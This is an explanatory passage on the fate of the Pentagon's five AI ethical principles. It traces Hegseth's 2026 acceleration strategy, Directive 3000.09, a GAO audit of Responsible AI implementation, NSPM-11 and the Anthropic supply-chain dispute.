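The contract clause makes legality the only test. A respectable argument for it is that elected governments and courts, rather than software companies, should decide what an army may do. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) objected to using legality as the only test and noted that the strategy does not mention the ethical use of AI at all. But the article wrongly described "meaningful human control" as the Pentagon's long-standing preference, when American diplomats had spent a decade arguing against that phrase.

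The published memo repeals neither Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon had revised in 2023, nor the five principles. But both are departmental policy, so on a plain reading the Barrier Removal Board could waive parts of them. Hegseth's definition keeps some of the principles' content, since a system that has to be accurate and secure also has to be fairly reliable, but it leaves out human judgment, traceability and the off switch. He also insists on a single accountable leader for each project. This makes accountability clearer, but that leader answers for delivering the project on time, while the first principle is about who answers for how people use the system afterwards.

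The argument for speed is strongest where mistakes do little harm, and the Board's proposed risk classification allowed for speed in those cases. Hegseth's seven leading projects range from software agents for office work to agents that assist with "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and he ordered officials to measure deployment speed for all seven. A new model every month may be fine for drafting memos, but in a targeting system each new model could make different mistakes from the last one.

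### Two meanings of "equitable"

Hegseth said at SpaceX, "Gone are the days of equitable AI", along with "other DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and social justice infusions". The Board used "equitable" more narrowly, to mean taking steps against unintended bias that would harm people. Its text contains no requirement for equal results across groups.

The two meanings do overlap in personnel software. Suppose a promotion tool gives women lower scores than men with the same record, and the services adjust it. The Board would have called that removing unwanted bias. Hegseth might call at least some such adjustments ideological tuning, especially those that used sex or race directly, which the Board thought was sometimes necessary.

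Hegseth and the Board differ more deeply over objectivity. Hegseth wants models that are "objectively truthful". The Board held that no AI system is neutral and called continual emphasis on "complete objectivity" misleading. A benchmark for factual accuracy could still serve both when the software is used in combat. Software that mistakes farmers for fighters is inaccurate as well as biased, and a test that included enough farmers would reveal the error. But a promotion tool can accurately predict whom past selection boards would have chosen and still repeat their prejudices.

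### Where the three views part

Whether a flexible standard constrains anyone depends partly on the rules around it. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks, the United States defended "appropriate" as a flexible term but also cited a firmer rule from Directive 3000.09. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time that its commander and operator intend or, if it cannot, stop or seek further human input. Engineers can test whether a weapon meets that rule. The Board extended the flexible term to all military AI without a comparable rule. Mako and Al-Thani suggest minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions, because they think the standard could otherwise become a formality.

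Supporters and critics also disagree about whether principles without enforcement can change what engineers build. The Board expected them to work through training, testing and research. Suchman feared that they would do little more than improve the Pentagon's reputation. A system that the Pentagon redesigned, delayed or cancelled because it fell short of one of the five principles would be better evidence than supportive statements from officials. Such statements cannot settle the question, because both sides would expect them.

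The critics and Hegseth cannot both be entirely right about speed. Principles that bind nobody cannot delay a project, although officials can delay one by adding reviews and paperwork in the principles' name. Hegseth's memo cites no project that the principles delayed. Most of the blockers he listed, such as contracting, hiring and data sharing, have little to do with the principles. Testing is the exception, because the fourth principle requires it throughout a system's life, and there is very little time to test a model that arrives within 30 days of its release.

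## What the Pentagon did with the principles after adopting them

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the five principles in a memo dated 21 February 2020, three days before the Pentagon announced them. In the announcement, it made the Joint AI Center responsible for coordinating their implementation. The principles contained no tasks, and the Pentagon took more than two years to write a full list of them.

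### From five sentences to 64 tasks

In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary, Kathleen Hicks, reaffirmed the principles in a second memo and set out a programme for applying them, called Responsible AI. Her memo named six priorities, or "tenets": governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, how the Department develops and buys AI, the requirements a system must meet, cooperation with industry and allies, and the workforce. The tenets are mostly about how the Department should organise itself, unlike the principles, which are about AI systems and the people responsible for them.

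The Pentagon set out the tasks in June 2022 in its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. The plan contained 64 "lines of effort", grouped by tenet, and assigned each one to a particular office or organisation. The new Chief Digital and AI Office, which replaced the Joint AI Center that year, was to lead and write guidance. The armed services and defence agencies were to do most of the work and find the staff and money for it themselves, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. One of the first tasks they completed was appointing officials to lead the rest.

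The Pentagon justified the plan partly by arguing that people hesitate to use AI they do not trust, so making the systems more trustworthy would get them into use sooner. More than three years later, Hegseth blamed the Pentagon's committees for holding AI back.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, applied the principles to individual projects. Its November 2021 guidelines guide companies and their military customers through planning, development and deployment. Before anyone builds a model, the team has to define the task, choose a measure of success, consider whom the system could harm and decide how to return to the old method if the system fails. One of the Unit's examples was a model that reads medical X-rays. Such a model can have a good average score and still fail patients with rare conditions, because there are too few of them to affect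 the average. Testers will notice only if they score the rare conditions separately, which lets them check the model against the equitable principle. The Unit wrote the guidelines for its own projects, not for the whole Department.

### A requirement for weapons

The principles gained their strongest standing in January 2023, when the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09. The new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), reprints all five as adopted. It requires that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed, developed, deployed and used in ways consistent with the principles and the 2022 plan. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets an operator has selected.

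Some of the Directive's other rules are more specific than the principles. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain a weapon's technologies and data sources, whereas the traceable principle does not mention explanation. The controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The older rule on how long an engagement may last now also covers its geographic area. Testers must try weapons in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts.

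Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins. A similar group must approve them again before the military fields them, and substantial changes to the software, targets or operating environment can require a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles are exempt from this review, but the five principles still apply to them. The Directive does not apply the principles to cyber systems or to anything that is not a weapon, so their authority over most military AI still comes from the memos.

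Three years after adopting the principles, the Pentagon was still working out what complying with them would involve. The Directive orders the AI office and the under secretary for research to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing them.

Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, called it "not a major policy change". That is true of the rules on autonomy but less true of the principles, which were not in the 2012 version. It is hard to know what difference the principles made. Later that year, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. If reviewers have sent a design back because it conflicted with a principle, outsiders would probably not hear of it.

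### The audit of October 2026

The best public evidence on projects comes from the GAO audit, which a Senate committee requested. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the Department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten parts as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. Their projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that can carry out a series of steps on its own.

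The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, and the auditors updated their project descriptions to March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the real number was higher. The auditors acknowledged that ten projects cannot represent all of them.

Nine of the ten organisations had set up bodies to oversee AI, or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities. Seven officials said that someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, but three did not know. Six said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said theirs had not.

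Most worryingly, four of the ten officials said their projects' requirements, the written statements of what a system must do, were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Contractors build to the requirements and testers check against them, so guidance missing from them is unlikely to affect the finished system. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still correct this. But the officials were describing their own projects and had little reason to understate their alignment.

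Some of the comments bear directly on the traceable principle. An Air Force response said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, the kind of information the Board had wanted the Pentagon to obtain during development. Bot Mutiny reported that the Marine Corps had a different problem, because the Pentagon's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems.

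Central coordination was poor. A working council, which had been the permanent forum for solving shared problems since May 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four of the organisations told the auditors that during those months they had problems the council could have helped with. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets.

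The Responsible AI Division had permission to fill ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, and had filled three by February 2026. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. GAO noted that the Pentagon had moved the whole AI office under the under secretary for research and engineering in August 2025. The office's head had previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary.

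By April 2026 the Pentagon had completed about 55 per cent of the 64 tasks, leaving 29 unfinished. Its own targets were 76 per cent for the 2025 fiscal year and 84 per cent for 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The AI office counted finished tasks but had no measure of how well the Department was putting Responsible AI into practice, so even by completing all 64 it could not have shown that the systems had become more trustworthy.

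Most of these problems predate Hegseth's strategy, and he has not fixed them. The council stopped meeting in the last months of the Biden administration, and the survey closed almost five months before he issued the strategy.

The auditors recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the Division's staffing. They also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. In an email, the Pentagon agreed with both new recommendations. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had implemented neither by 22 October.

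### What became of the twelve recommendations

The Board's own recommendations fared unevenly. The table gives their state in late 2026.

| Recommendation | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Issue the principles as lasting policy | Done for weapons, through Directive 3000.09; memos cover the rest |
| Assess whether the Department follows them | In part: officials track tasks, not results |
| Set up a senior steering committee | In part: the standing council is a working-level body and lapsed for months |
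| Improve testing | In part: the Directive assigns the work for weapons |
| Set benchmarks | In part: the Directive calls for minimum levels of reliability for autonomy in weapons |
| Teach AI skills at every level | In part: the AI office offers training |
| Classify uses of AI by risk | No lasting department-wide scheme |
| Develop AI engineering as a discipline | Unclear |
| Fund work on reproducible results | Unclear |
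| Start a university research programme on safety | Unclear |
| Study deterrence and escalation | Unclear |
| Hold an annual AI safety conference | Unclear |

Training is hard to plan because the Pentagon has not worked out who its AI workers are. In an earlier audit, the GAO recommended that the Pentagon set a timetable for defining and identifying them. The Pentagon partly agreed and planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish.

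The lack of a risk classification matters more, because so much of the Board's advice relied on one. The closest equivalent was a list of prohibited and "high-impact" uses of AI, in a framework the Biden White House issued under a national security memorandum of October 2024. Trump rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance in June 2026.

### Where the principles stand now

The five principles still appear to be in force. The Pentagon apparently has not withdrawn Esper's memo, despite Hegseth's January 2026 order to realign existing guidance. Nine months after that order, GAO still described Responsible AI as the approach that "implements DOD AI Ethical Principles". But the principles have only modest authority outside weapons. Czyz told NPR that the 2021 tenets, which grew out of the principles, come from a memo and are "not a department instruction".

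A presidential order that Trump signed on 5 June 2026 now puts more pressure on the Pentagon's five AI principles. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires all AI adopted by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It neither mentions nor revokes the principles.

Two of the four terms, reliability and controllability, are close to principles the Pentagon already had. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions, and controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system. Robustness is more demanding than anything in the adopted text because it includes performance outside the intended operating conditions. The fourth principle requires testing only within defined uses. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives,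 has no direct counterpart.

NSPM-11 has weaker equivalents of the other three principles. It makes commanders accountable for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but not for AI use in general. "Ideological bias" is narrower than the unintended bias in the equitable principle, which need not involve ideology. Trump ordered training and standard testing methods, but he did not require anyone to understand how a system was developed, which the traceable principle does.

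NSPM-11 also addresses Trump's concern that a supplier might switch off a military system. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. The Board had not considered this question when it debated whether a person or a machine should operate the off switch.

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. As of early December 2026, the latest public version appears to be the 2023 text, which includes all five principles, although the Pentagon may have written a new version without releasing it. Any new version has to be consistent with NSPM-11, and Trump told the Pentagon to revise its other relevant policies afterwards. He did not order it to remove the principles, but nothing obliges it to keep them. Some revision would be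 reasonable in any case. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued that the Directive's definitions need updating.

The dispute with Anthropic was about who may set limits on military AI. In early 2026 the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. A divided appeals court upheld the label in September, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The five principles could not settle the dispute because they do not specify which uses are off limits. The Council on Foreign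 Relations, a think tank, considers the question still open under NSPM-11 and asked whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits.

The Board that wrote the principles had little say in what the Pentagon did with them. In early 2021 the new Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin, dismissed its members along with those of many other Pentagon advisory committees. The Board returned in 2022 under Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. In early 2026 the Pentagon merged it with the older Defense Science Board to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board.
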